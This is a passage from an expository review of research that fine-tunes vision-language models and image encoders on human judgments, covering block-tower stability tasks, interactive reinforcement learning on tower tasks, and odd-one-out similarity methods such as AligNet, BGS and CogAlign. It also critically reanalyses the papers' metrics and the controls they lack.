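Fine-tuning on a narrow set of answers can damage abilities a model already had. Binz and colleagues describe the poorer match with people after assistant training as an example of this "alignment tax". Fine-tuning on human judgments could do similar damage. A model trained on thousands of answers about towers may get worse at reading instructions or describing other pictures. It may also repeat people's mistakes when a user wants correct answers.

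A common remedy is to mix in ordinary training examples, such as general questions about images with good answers. If they make up a share w of the training data, the average loss is

L = (1 − w) L_human + w L_ordinary

With w = 0.2, one example in five is ordinary. OpenAI used a version of this remedy for InstructGPT in 2022, adding ordinary pretraining text to reduce the drop in scores on standard language tests. In human-judgment fine-tuning, adding ordinary examples could also make the model's answers less human-like, because training on them usually rewards a single confident answer. Researchers would therefore need to try several values of w and measure both general ability and how closely the model's answers match people's.

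Another option is to penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, as HaDola and *SHALA-LLM* do. LoRA also makes the damage reversible, because removing the added matrices restores the original model. Being able to restore the original is enough if the fine-tuned version only has to judge towers, but a version meant to simulate people on other tasks needs to keep its general abilities.

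## Training on people's judgments about falling blocks

*Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) compares a multimodal model trained on correct answers about pictures of block towers with one trained on people's answers to the same pictures. The model trained on people's answers agreed with people roughly twice as well as the other model on simulated towers and three times as well on photographs of real ones. Neither model could answer a different question about blocks.

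### The towers, the pyramids and the people who judged them

The team made its pictures in a physics simulator. Each tower has two to seven blocks, with random sizes, colours, rotations and offsets. Taller towers fall more easily, so the team allowed smaller offsets as the number of blocks grew. This kept roughly half the towers stable at every height, so a model could not do well just by counting blocks.

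The second task uses pyramids of 3, 6, 10 or 15 blocks. One block in each pyramid is red, and it is never the top one. The model has to judge whether any other blocks would fall if the red one were not there, which depends on whether the remaining blocks are stable. In the smallest pyramid, one block rests on two others, so taking away a lower block leaves a tower of two that either stands or falls. A model that had learned to judge the stability of towers in general should therefore have an advantage on pyramids.

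Schulze Buschoff and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL. They added LoRA matrices to the vision encoder and the language model, and trained for ten passes over 10,000 pictures. They trained separate copies on short towers (two to four blocks), tall towers (five to seven), small pyramids and large pyramids. The scores are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

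The training answers came from about 100 people, each of whom judged about 100 short towers that nobody else saw. A separate group of 100 people all judged the same 120 test towers, with ten stable and ten unstable towers at each height, and another 100 judged 80 pyramids. Participants earned a one-cent bonus for each correct answer and took about ten minutes to judge 100 towers. For the photographs, the team reused the answers of the 107 people in its earlier study.

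### Accuracy on new towers and new tasks

Before training, the models performed at about chance on both tasks. After training on the correct answers for short towers, they judged 68% to 83% of new short towers correctly, depending on tower height and model. People were right on 62% of two-block towers, 71% of three-block towers and 68% of four-block towers.

The models trained on short towers also improved on taller ones, though they improved less as the height increased. Training on tall towers was less effective, and even on tall towers those models did no better than the ones trained on short towers. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggest that tall towers are harder to learn from because their stability is harder to judge; people were right on only 56% of seven-block towers.

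Pyramids were easier. People's accuracy rose from 68% on the smallest to 76% on the largest. The 7B models improved on all sizes, whether they were trained on small or large pyramids.

Changing the look of the towers hurt the models' performance much more than changing their height. On photographs of real towers of two to four blocks, the 7B model trained on short simulated towers was above chance only for the four-block ones. Some models did worse than chance at certain heights. No model trained on only one task did well on the other.

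However, the 7B model can do both tasks. Copies trained on 5,000 towers and 5,000 pyramids were almost as accurate on each task as copies trained on that task alone. They also did somewhat better on the photographs and agreed with people more closely. But the models that judged short simulated towers best tended to do badly on photographs of two- and three-block towers, which suggests they had learned something specific to the simulator's pictures.

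Training on people's answers also made the 7B model considerably more accurate, though slightly less than training on the correct answers did. Its accuracy similarly fell as the towers got taller. It was probably more accurate than the people it learned from for at least some tower heights, since only 63.5% of their answers were correct.

### Agreement with people

The table gives the 7B models' average error consistency with individual people, from the preprint.

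| What the model learned from | Simulated towers | Photographs of towers | Pyramids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about short towers | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| People's answers about short towers | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Correct answers about small pyramids | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.42 |

According to the preprint's abstract, fine-tuning doesn't produce robust, human-like generalisation to pictures that look different or to other cognitive tasks. The published abstract limits this claim to "task-specific fine-tuning". The model trained on people's answers lost little of its agreement with people on photographs, where the towers looked different, which suggests a further exception.

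It is unclear how close 0.35 is to human level, because Schulze Buschoff and colleagues show people's agreement with each other as bars in a chart, without printing the numbers. Readers therefore can't calculate exactly how much of the gap training closed.

The confidence intervals don't account for which towers were tested. If we assume that people's error consistency with each other is about 0.3 and that the two tower models disagree on 30% of towers, the choice of towers gives the difference between the models' scores a standard error of roughly 0.05 with 120 test towers, or 0.07 if the scores cover only the 60 short ones. The observed difference is 0.18, so the choice of towers is unlikely to explain it.

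### What the model learned from people

The model could have raised its error consistency just by learning to say Yes as often as people do. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues report no answer rates for either people or models. But their other figures give a good idea of how often people said Yes in the training set. Suppose half the towers fall, a share a of people's answers are correct and a share q are Yes. The correlation between people's answers and the truth is then

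r = (2a − 1) / (2√(q(1 − q)))

With a = 0.635, the numerator is 0.27. The published correlation is also 0.27, so the denominator must be about 1, which means people said Yes to about half of the towers (q ≈ 0.5). Allowing for rounding, the Yes rate was between 40% and 60%. A Yes rate of 80% would have given a correlation of 0.34.

If the people who judged the test towers answered at similar rates, a model that always said Yes would score at most 0.20 with them, well below 0.35. But this limit depends heavily on the share of towers that fall. If 52% fell, people could have said Yes almost 70% of the time. Even so, a model that mostly said Yes would be right on only about half the test towers, and this model was clearly more accurate.

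Accuracy could also raise the scores, because the team probably computed chance agreement from answer rates. In that case, if a person with accuracy p and a model with accuracy A each say Yes half the time and make unrelated errors, their expected score is

κ = (2p − 1)(2A − 1)

On short towers, people were right about 67% of the time. A model with 75% accuracy, near the middle of the range for models trained on the correct answers, would score 0.34 × 0.50 = 0.17 from accuracy alone. The 7B model trained on correct answers also scored 0.17, so it may have learned nothing about people's particular mistakes. If the published score covers all six heights, accuracy explains somewhat less of it, because people and the model were both less accurate on tall towers.

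The same applies to pyramids, where training on correct answers gave the highest agreement in the table, 0.42. People were right on 72% of the pyramids, so a model that was right on all of them would have an agreement of 0.44 with people. A very accurate model could therefore reach 0.42 without being trained on human answers.

The model trained on people's answers scored 0.35, which accuracy can't explain. It was less accurate than the model trained on correct answers, and even a perfect model would score only 0.34 on the short towers and 0.26 across all heights. The model trained on people's answers must therefore have agreed with people about particular towers. If the score covers all heights and the model's answers were about evenly split, it must also have been wrong about some towers that most people got wrong.

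The results on photographs support the same conclusion. People judged 65.6% of the photographs correctly, so a model that judged every photograph correctly would score about 0.31 if half the photographed towers fell. The model trained on people's answers also scored 0.31, but it is very unlikely to have judged nearly every photograph correctly.

The model therefore seems to have learned something that influences people's judgments and is visible in both simulated and real towers. It might be how far the blocks jut out or lean to one side, or something much cruder, such as the number of blocks. Suppose people say Yes to 30% of two-block towers, 50% of three-block towers and 70% of four-block towers, whether or not the towers fall. A model using only the number of blocks, which always says No to two and Yes to four and splits its answers evenly on three, would agree with them 63% of the time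 and have an error consistency of 0.27.

Counting blocks would also work on photographs. Researchers could test whether a model does this by computing error consistency separately for each tower height, but Schulze Buschoff and colleagues report only overall scores.

### Did the wrong answers help by accident?

People's errors may have helped the model with photographs by making it harder to learn fine details that predict stability only in the simulator. This explanation doesn't depend on how people think, and it would fit the finding that models good at short simulated towers tended to do badly on photographs.

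A simple control would be to train a model on the correct answers with 36.5% of them flipped at random. These labels would be as inaccurate as people's, but the errors would have no human pattern. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues did not include this control. Shuffling people's answers among towers with the same height and outcome would be more informative. It would preserve people's accuracy, how often they gave each answer and any bias about height, but remove the link between an answer and a particular tower. If a model trained on the shuffled answers scored as well as the original model, the original probably had not learned how people judge individual towers.

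Random errors could plausibly explain part of the result on photographs but not all of it. If they raised the model's accuracy there to 75%, its errors were unrelated to people's, and both answers were equally common, its expected score would be about 0.16, half that of the model trained on people's answers. Training on both towers and pyramids also improved agreement on photographs, so variety in the training data can help without any human answers.

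The team also didn't train a model on people's answers about pyramids, or on their answers to both tasks. It scored only each model's preferred answer, although the models gave probabilities. With 100 answers to each test tower, the team could have checked whether a model was less certain about towers that divided people.

### Why the pyramids may have failed

The tower models may have scored near zero on pyramids without answering at random. A pyramid stands while the red block is in place, so a model that ignored the words about removing the block and judged the picture as it was would answer No every time. It would be right on half the pyramids and score about zero when compared with people's judgments.

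In that case, the model would have learned something about stability but fail to apply it to an imagined change. Random answers would suggest that it could not interpret the new pictures at all. Both explanations predict the same average score, so the answer rates on pyramids would help distinguish them here too. The results from training on both tasks show that the 7B model can learn to answer both questions, but not that it learns a single idea of stability and uses it for both.

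### Learning by building towers

The models may have transferred poorly because they only looked at towers and never built any. Many developmental psychologists believe that children learn physics by handling objects and seeing their predictions fail. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026), three of the same researchers and a new colleague tested whether models can learn physics in a similar way.

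Their main model was Qwen3-VL-8B, again compressed and trained with LoRA. They used towers of identical cubes, seen from a fixed camera and perfectly stacked except for one block. In half the tasks the misplaced block was on top of the tower, and in the others it was on the floor beside it. There were four tasks:

- **Judge:** say whether a tower with a displaced top block is stable.
- **Slide top:** give the distance to move the top block left or right to make the tower as stable as possible.
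- **Slide side:** give the horizontal distance to move the block on the floor so that it lines up with the tower.
- **Place side:** give both the horizontal and the vertical distance to put that block on top of the tower.

One set of models learned from examples of correct answers, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The other set learned by reinforcement learning, with a method called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each picture, the model produces 16 answers, and the simulator's geometry determines a reward r for each one. Training then compares each answer with the rest of the group:

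advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. In the sliding tasks, a move that leaves the block a distance d from the best position scores 20·exp(−d²) if the tower stands and 2·exp(−d²) − 2 if it falls. A perfect move therefore scores 20, and a move that makes the tower fall scores 0 or less. An unreadable answer loses 5 points. In the judging task, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an unreadable one −1.

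The table shows the average rewards on new pictures after 10,000 training steps. The first number in each cell is for reinforcement learning and the second for supervised training.

| Tested on | Trained on Judge | Trained on Slide top | Trained on Slide side | Trained on Place side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (maximum 1) | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.60 | −0.26 / 0.51 |
| Slide top (maximum 20) | 10.6 / 12.2 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 0.04 / −0.06 | 0.75 / −0.21 |
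| Slide side (maximum 20) | −0.37 / −0.37 | −0.15 / −0.26 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 5.4 / 19.3 |
| Place side (maximum 20) | −0.72 / −0.76 | −0.54 / −0.58 | 3.7 / −5.0 | 17.3 / 19.9 |

Both methods taught the models the task they were trained on almost perfectly, but neither produced reliable transfer to other tasks. The clearest failure was between the two sliding tasks, which require the same kind of answer and differ mainly in how far the block has to move. A model with a perfect score on sliding the top block scored below zero on sliding the side block. Learning to move one block by trial and error had not taught it how distance in the picture generally relates to distance in the answer.

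Some learning transferred between tasks that shared pictures. Learning to slide the top block helped with judging stability, since both depend on how far that block is from the centre. Reinforcement learning did better here, reaching 0.79 against 0.62 for the other method. The paper's text gives 0.624 for both methods, but two of its tables give 0.788 for reinforcement learning, so the text's figure for reinforcement learning is probably a mistake.

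The high rewards of 10.6 and 12.2 for models that moved from the judging task to the sliding task are hard to interpret, because a model that always answered 0 would leave every tower as it was and still earn a large reward for each one that was already standing.

Some low scores came from answer format. After reinforcement learning on the two-distance task, the model often still gave two numbers when the new task asked for one. Counting only readable answers raises its average reward on sliding the side block from 5.4 to 12.8. When the same model judged stability, 5,770 of its 10,000 answers were unreadable, but 74% of the rest were correct. Supervised training transferred much better from placing the side block to sliding it, with a reward of 19.3, so reinforcement learning had no consistent advantage.

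### An older model and longer training

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model of similar size, transferred less between tasks than Qwen3-VL-8B. Its training transferred only from placing the side block to sliding it, where the horizontal part of the answer is the same. Training it to slide the top block did not help it judge stability.

Learning to slide the top block did, however, help the older model learn to judge stability. After 100 steps of supervised training on judging stability, copies that had first learned to slide the block by supervised training reached 78% to 84% accuracy, and those that had learned it by reinforcement learning reached 59% to 75%. The original model was less accurate after the same 100 steps, even though all its answers were readable by then. A test without further training can therefore miss knowledge that would help a model learn a related task faster.

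Size probably doesn't explain the difference between the two Qwen models. The much larger Qwen3-VL-32B showed no meaningful transfer after reinforcement learning on sliding the top block, and only some transfer to judging after supervised training. Llama 3.2 11B and Gemma 3 12B also failed to transfer after reinforcement learning.

More training didn't help either. When the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for up to 48,000 steps, even its limited transfer disappeared. Letting it reason, using smaller LoRA matrices and leaving the vision encoder unchanged made no difference.

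Reinforcement learning did have one benefit when the model learned two tasks in succession. After learning to slide the side block and then to judge displaced top blocks, the model could still do both. A model given supervised training in the same order quickly lost the first skill, although mixing the two tasks largely prevented this. But even after reinforcement learning on both tasks, the model couldn't slide the top block, a task that combined an action and a set of pictures it already knew.

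The experiment is a limited test of learning from interaction, because in the main tasks the models make one move, receive a reward and never see the resulting tower. The team also tried a three-picture version, in which the model saw the results of two earlier moves before choosing its own. Qwen3-VL-8B learned this version well but could not transfer the skill to a single picture of the same problem.

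### Did the models learn physics or a shortcut?

The Qwen3-VL-8B models trained to judge stability were roughly 60% accurate on photographs of real towers, with little difference between the two training methods. With only 100 photographs, that accuracy is barely distinguishable from chance. Models trained on the other tasks scored between 31% and 57%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even training on stability judgments did not transfer to the photographs.

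The team also trained linear classifiers to predict stability from each layer's internal states. The classifiers were very accurate, even before the models were fine-tuned. But this doesn't show that the models understood balance, because with a fixed camera and identical blocks, a few pixels along the middle of the picture reveal whether the top block is too far to one side. The same shortcut could explain why the fine-tuned models did so well in the simulator and so badly on photographs.

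This follow-up used no human answers in training and compared models with people only on average accuracy, so it didn't test whether learning by trial and error makes a model's mistakes more human-like. It also didn't revisit the earlier finding that a model trained on people's answers kept most of its agreement with people on photographs. Repeating the photograph test with newer models trained on people's answers would show whether that finding holds beyond Qwen2-VL.

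Human-like answers may be a problem when the goal is to judge towers correctly. *From Diagnosis to Improvement* (2025) attributes many models' errors in spatial and physical reasoning to human-like biases and a lack of deep reasoning. After supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B outperformed leading commercial models of the time on the study's tests, but it still generalised poorly to new physical situations.

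Training a model to describe a scene may transfer better than training it to answer Yes or No. In *Physics Context Builders* (2025), small multimodal models learned to write detailed physical descriptions, which a larger model then used to answer questions. The method raised average accuracy by up to 13.8% on complex physical reasoning tasks and transferred well from simulated falling towers to real ones. The larger model did not have to learn to link simulated images directly to Yes or No, which may be why the switch to real images did less harm.

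## Training on people's judgments of similarity

Judgments of similarity have no correct answers. Given a dog, a cat and a hammer, nothing makes the hammer objectively the odd one out. Researchers therefore can't compare a model trained on people's judgments with one trained on the correct answers, as they could in the block-tower experiment. They need another control, such as a model that learned its similarities from captions.

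Three recent methods use odd-one-out choices as training data. AligNet and behavioural geometric supervision (BGS) change the internal representations of image and video encoders. These encoders output lists of numbers rather than words, so researchers infer an encoder's choice by comparing its representations of the three items. CogAlign trains complete multimodal models to write a reason and then an answer.

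| Method | What it trains | Training data | How researchers get the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AligNet | Image encoders | 10 million triplets of images, labelled by a model that learned from people | From the similarities between its representations |
| BGS | Image and video encoders | 24,096 human choices among video clips | From the similarities between its representations |
| CogAlign | Multimodal models that write text | 80,000 human choices, each with a machine-written reason | From its written answer |

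### Why odd-one-out choices suit training

A single choice provides information about three similarities at once. In the earlier example, the dog and the cat had a similarity of 2, and the model picked the hammer with a probability of 0.71. If a person also picks the hammer, the training loss L is −ln 0.71, or 0.34. The slope of this loss shows how to change each similarity s, where p is the probability that a pair is the most similar of the three:

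∂L/∂s = p − 1 for the pair the person left together, and ∂L/∂s = p for each of the other pairs

The slopes are −0.29 for the dog and the cat, 0.16 for the dog and the hammer, and 0.13 for the cat and the hammer. Training changes each similarity in the direction opposite to its slope, so the dog and the cat become more similar and the hammer becomes less similar to both.

Large collections of these choices exist, including the 4.70 million in THINGS-data. The main problem with training on them is that most methods assign each pair of items one fixed similarity, but how similar two items seem to people depends on what else they are looking at.

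*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) tested models that adjust the similarities between images according to a context image. The data came from people who had picked the two of eight images most like a central one. The central image served as the context, and each triplet combined the two chosen images with one of the rest, which counted as the odd one out. In one triplet, with a deer as the context, people's choices grouped a dog with a horse-drawn cart and left out a canoe. A model with fixed similarities grouped the canoe with the cart, since both are vehicles. Adjusting the similarities for context improved accuracy by up to 15%, and it also helped models already trained with AligNet. The effect on ordinary odd-one-out choices is probably smaller, because these participants were comparing every image with the central one.

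### From 1,854 photographs to 10 million triplets

THINGS-data has millions of choices but only 1,854 photographs, one for each object. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found that training image encoders directly on these choices led to overfitting and usually made them worse at recognising categories from a single example. AligNet, which the team published in *Nature* in November 2025, instead trains one "teacher" model on the human choices and uses it to label many more images for "student" models.

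The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, an encoder trained to match images with captions. The team left its weights unchanged and learned a matrix W and a vector b that turn each representation x into Wx + b. The training targets were probabilities from a statistical model of the human choices that estimates how divided people would be over each triplet. A penalty kept W close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so that the images closest to each other would mostly stay close. The transformation raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, compared with an estimated noise ceiling of 66.7%.

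The team then ran the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition, through the teacher and sorted them into clusters of similar images. For each new triplet, it drew two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probability the teacher assigned to each pair being the most similar. It made 10 million triplets this way, without people judging any of them.

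Finally, the students learned to reproduce these probabilities. If t is the teacher's probability for a pair and q the student's, the loss for one triplet is

L = Σ t log(t/q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The sum covers the three pairs. The second term penalises moving the student's weights θ far from their starting values θ₀. The main tests used seven students with the same basic design but different sizes and previous training. Some had learned from labelled images, some from captions and some from images alone.

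### How much the human choices added

A student can improve by copying the teacher's general knowledge of images, even if the human choices contribute nothing. To measure this effect, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained control students on similarities from the original teacher, which had not been trained on human choices.

They also collected Levels, a new set of human choices about ImageNet photographs. It contains choices from 473 participants, with five people judging each triplet. Some triplets show three unrelated things, some show three things from the same category, and others show two from one category and one from another. The table averages the published scores of the seven students.

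| Odd-one-out accuracy | Before training | Control, original teacher | AligNet | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 41.5% | 48.2% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Levels, unrelated things | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% | 61.9% |
| Levels, same category | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Levels, two of one category | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 89.2% |

The human choices helped most with unrelated objects, where they account for 12.7 of the 23 points gained. They added only about three points for objects of the same category and two where the categories made the answer fairly obvious. This makes sense because most triplets in THINGS show unrelated objects, so the choices contain little information about how people compare, for example, two kinds of chair.

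On two kinds of triplet, the AligNet students scored above the human benchmark, which is how often one participant agrees with the majority of the others. Scoring above it therefore doesn't make a model more human-like than a person.

Some of the encoders already contained most of the information needed. For the student version of SigLIP, learning only a matrix and a vector, as was done for the teacher, raised accuracy on THINGS from 43.2% to 61.5%, close to the 62.5% reached with full AligNet training. This encoder mainly needed its existing information reweighted. A mid-sized encoder trained on labelled images needed deeper changes, since it reached only 45.5% with the matrix and vector but 60.5% with AligNet.

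AligNet also brought the students' uncertainty closer to people's. On triplets of unrelated things, the correlation between a student's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5, although training didn't use response times. But this isn't independent evidence of a shared process, because people took longer on triplets they disagreed on, and the teacher had learned from estimates of how much people disagreed.

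Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered in words, scored 61.3% both on unrelated things and on things of the same category. The AligNet students scored much higher on unrelated things and about the same on things of the same category. But the AligNet results come from encoders alone. A multimodal model built on one of these encoders might not give more human-like answers, because its language model could lose the encoder's information or use it differently.

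### Effects on other vision tasks

Making similarities more human-like also seemed to help with ordinary image recognition. With one labelled example per category, classifiers built on the students' representations improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The students also got better at recognising categories when the test images showed subtypes that were missing from training, such as other breeds of dog. On photographs selected because they fool image classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

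However, most of the one-example gain came from copying the teacher. The control students improved nearly as much. AligNet beat them by small margins in 80 of 110 combinations, so the human choices probably help a little with recognising new categories. The benefits also shrink for stronger encoders. SigLIP2, a newer version of SigLIP, gained little or got slightly worse on tests with unusual images.

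### Learning how people compare social scenes

Photographs of single objects leave out much of what people notice about each other. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) collected 49,484 odd-one-out choices from 245 people about 250 three-second clips of two people interacting. They asked participants to focus on what the people in the clips were doing.

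They kept 50 clips for testing and trained only on choices among the other 200. This makes it a stricter test than THINGS, where the same objects appear in the training and test triplets. However, the test set is small, with 368 triplets compared with 24,096 for training. Together, the two sets contain just under half of the choices, presumably because the rest mixed training and test clips.

The training loss has two parts. The first deals with one triplet at a time. If a person left clips i and j together and rejected k, and d is the distance between two representations, the loss is

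L_triplet = max{0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2}

The loss is zero when the rejected clip is at least 0.2 further from i than j is. If j is 0.5 from i and the rejected clip is 0.6 from i, the order is right but the gap is 0.1 too small, so the loss is 0.1.

The second part of the loss concerns the overall structure of the similarity judgments. Six times in each pass through the data, the training program takes 24 clips and correlates the model's distances between them with human distances, which are based on how often people left each pair together. This part of the loss is the negative of that correlation, so training increases the correlation. The first part has more weight early in training, and the second part's weight then grows until the two are equal. Garcia and Isik used LoRA, which changed less than 2% of each model's weights.

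| Model | R² before | R² after | Odd-one-out accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, large | 0.087 | 0.172 | 60.1% | 71.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, base | 0.058 | 0.165 | 63.9% | 70.7% |
| TimeSformer | 0.102 | 0.162 | 63.6% | 74.5% |
| CLIP | 0.127 | 0.156 | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| VideoMAE | 0.087 | 0.124 | 66.8% | 64.6% |

R² here measures how closely the model's distances between unseen clips match people's. It rose for every model, but accuracy on single choices fell slightly for CLIP and VideoMAE. With 368 triplets, each accuracy is uncertain by about five points either way, so those drops may be due to chance. The accuracy of V-JEPA 2.1 before training is also unclear, because the main text gives 57.6% and the appendix 63.9%.

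Garcia and Isik compare the scores with a ceiling of 0.213, and V-JEPA 2.1 reaches more than three-quarters of that. But 0.213 is the R² expected from a second group of participants, and a perfect model could reach about 0.46. The human data are also very noisy, because each of the 637 pairs of clips in the test triplets appears fewer than two times on average.

### Could captions have taught the same thing?

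Before training, the best predictor of people's choices was a language model given captions of the clips, with an R² of 0.134. The fine-tuned video models might have learned only the information a caption would contain. To check, Garcia and Isik trained another copy of V-JEPA 2.1 with the same loss, but took the choices and distances from the caption model instead of people. This copy scored 0.123.

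Training on caption similarities produced about three-fifths of the gain in R², from 0.058 to 0.123, and training on human choices produced the rest. The paper's conclusion that captions are ruled out as the explanation is therefore too strong. A separate analysis gives a similar result. After training on human choices, V-JEPA 2.1 accounted for about 15% of the variation in human distances, up from 5%. Of that increase, 8 percentage points overlapped with what the captions predicted and 2 did not.

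Even the advantage over captions is somewhat uncertain. Garcia and Isik give an interval for the improvement over the untrained model, +0.065 to +0.173, but not for the difference between human and caption training. They also treat pairs of clips as independent, although the pairs reuse the same 50 clips, so the interval is probably too narrow. The benefit of combining the two losses is less certain still, because training on single triplets alone gave an R² of 0.158.

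Garcia and Isik also tested the fine-tuned V-JEPA 2.1 on animations of two geometric shapes moving around in two dimensions. They froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its representations of 400 labelled animations. The classifier then sorted 100 new animations by whether the shapes were friendly, neutral or hostile. Its accuracy was 81%, compared with 55% for the model before fine-tuning. Average agreement between people was about 83%. The animations have no faces or bodies, so the model must have learned something about movement or interaction that doesn't depend on them.

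Garcia and Isik call this zero-shot transfer, which usually means success without any examples of the new task. Their classifier was given 400 examples, although none were used to train the encoder. The comparison with the untrained model also doesn't show that human choices were necessary. Testing the caption-trained copy on the same animations would help show whether they were.

They also report that the fine-tuned model's attention moved towards faces, gaze and hands, but their evidence for this is a few example clips. Their figure for all 250 clips measures how much the attention maps changed, not whether attention moved towards people.

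### Adding reasons to the choices

AligNet and BGS adjust a model's similarities without teaching it what makes two things similar. E and colleagues wanted a model to learn this too, to go beyond what they call behavioural mimicry. Their method, CogAlign, trains Qwen3-VL models on human choices from THINGS together with written reasons.

These reasons come from a statistical model that Hebart and colleagues had fitted to 4.1 million pooled choices, not from participants explaining their choices. The model describes each object with 66 non-negative numbers, one for each quality, such as "animal-related", "metallic or artificial" and "round". It calculates the similarity of two objects by multiplying their numbers for each quality and adding up the 66 products.

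CogAlign uses this model to guess which quality mattered most in each choice. It removes one quality at a time and recalculates the probability p of the choice the person made:

Δ = |p − p without the quality|

Suppose "animal-related" contributes 1.6 to the similarity of 2 between the dog and the cat, and nothing to the other pairs. Without it, that similarity drops to 0.4, and the probability that the hammer is the odd one out falls from 0.71 to 0.33. If no other quality has a larger effect, the formula selects "animal-related" as the reason. The formula uses only the size of the change, not its direction, so it can select a quality that made the person's choice less likely.

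A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then writes a paragraph based on the quality. The published prompt gives it the names and descriptions of the three objects and the name of the quality, but not the person's choice, so the paragraph can support an object the person didn't choose. In the paper's example, the person picked the corset as the odd one out from a corset, some bacon and a piggy bank, perhaps because the other two have to do with pigs. The selected quality was "food-related", and the model wrote that bacon is food and the other two are not, which would make bacon the odd one out. The training text still ends with the corset as the answer.

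Other reasons had similar flaws. E and colleagues had another model, Kimi-K3, grade a sample of them. It rated 93% as using the selected quality, but only 73% as factually correct and 70% as logically supporting the answer. It rated the connection between the quality and the objects as forced in 45%.

Even a well-written reason may not be the participant's actual reason, because the statistical model describes people in general. One person may have chosen by colour where most would choose by function. Many choices also depend on several qualities together, as E and colleagues acknowledge, but CogAlign names only one.

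### What CogAlign changed

The training set combined 80,000 odd-one-out examples with about 229,000 ordinary ones, such as captions and questions about images, to protect the models' other abilities. In the odd-one-out examples, the models learned to describe each object, give a reason and then answer. The human choice took up only a few words at the end, so most of the training signal came from text that no participant wrote.

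E and colleagues tested the models on 453,642 other human choices from THINGS:

| Qwen3-VL model | Untrained, answering at once | Untrained, reasoning first | CogAlign | Gain over reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 41.48% | 53.37% | 56.81% | 3.44 points |
| 8B | 40.46% | 52.28% | 56.99% | 4.71 points |
| 30B | 37.09% | 55.38% | 56.21% | 0.83 points |

The 8B model improved most and the 30B model hardly at all. All three reached about the same accuracy after training, so models that were already good gained little. E and colleagues suggest that naming one quality per choice, and using only 2% of the available choices, limited how far any model could improve. This is plausible because the statistical model that supplied the qualities reaches 64% by using all 66 of them.

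The AligNet students, which are small image encoders that don't produce text, reached about 61% on THINGS, though not necessarily on the same triplets. Human-like similarities are therefore easier to find in a model's representations than in its written answers. That may be partly because a written answer also depends on how the model describes the objects and reasons about them.

### Does CogAlign go beyond mimicry?

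Showing that the reasons taught the models something extra requires a comparison with a model trained on the choices alone. E and colleagues report one such comparison in an appendix, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Before any training, the model was 56.6% accurate when it reasoned. Its accuracy was 56.2% after training on choices alone and 59.3% after CogAlign.

The content of the reasons also mattered. When Qwen3-VL-4B trained on general step-by-step reasons that didn't use the selected qualities, its accuracy fell from 53.4% to 47.6%. Training on just the name of the quality lowered it to 42.8%. But reasons about the same qualities in another language model's words worked almost as well as the originals, reaching 56.5% accuracy.

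These results suggest that the selected qualities carry useful information, but they don't show that the models learned how people decide. CogAlign may have had more data about what people choose. The qualities come from a statistical model fitted to 4.1 million choices, so a reason that describes a corset as "textile" carries information from thousands of other choices about corsets. A model trained on 80,000 choices without reasons never receives that information. Training another copy on the statistical model's probabilities for the same triplets, as AligNet does with its teacher's probabilities, would give it much of that information without any reasons.

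It is also unclear whether the model trained on choices alone was allowed to reason before answering. If it wasn't, it should be compared with an untrained model that also answers without reasoning. E and colleagues don't report that score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the untrained Qwen3-VL models scored only 37% to 41% without reasoning. Training on choices alone might then have produced a large gain and matched reasoning while using far less text.

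Another limitation is that the objects in the test triplets probably also appeared in training. E and colleagues held out triplets but don't mention holding out any of the 1,854 objects. In a random sample of 80,000 triplets, each object would appear about 130 times. A model could learn that people treat the corset as clothing and apply this to every new triplet containing it, without learning anything about how people would judge an unfamiliar object. Holding out a few hundred objects, as Garcia and Isik did with clips, would test whether the model can predict judgments of unfamiliar objects.

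Finally, the written reasons may not explain the models' own answers. A model can learn to write a paragraph about food and then choose the corset, as in its training text. E and colleagues say that the reasons let readers inspect each decision, but three in ten training reasons don't support the answer, so a reader can't assume that the stated quality determined the choice.

### General abilities and brain activity

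CogAlign improved all three models on MMMU, a general benchmark of university-level questions with images, but none of them on MMBench, a broader test of image understanding.

| Benchmark and Qwen3-VL model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, 4B | 48.44% | 51.56% | +3.12 points |
| MMMU, 8B | 50.67% | 54.22% | +3.55 points |
| MMMU, 30B | 53.22% | 57.56% | +4.34 points |
| MMBench, 4B | 82.96% | 81.39% | −1.57 points |
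| MMBench, 8B | 83.91% | 83.86% | −0.05 points |
| MMBench, 30B | 87.44% | 83.86% | −3.58 points |

The repeated 83.86% is a real tie, not a copying mistake. The two models have different scores in each category, but both answered 1,496 of 1,784 questions correctly. The 30B model therefore lost its whole advantage over the 8B model on this test.

The human choices may not have caused the gains or the losses, since nearly three-quarters of the training examples were ordinary ones. A copy trained only on the ordinary examples would separate the effects of the two kinds of data, but E and colleagues don't report one.

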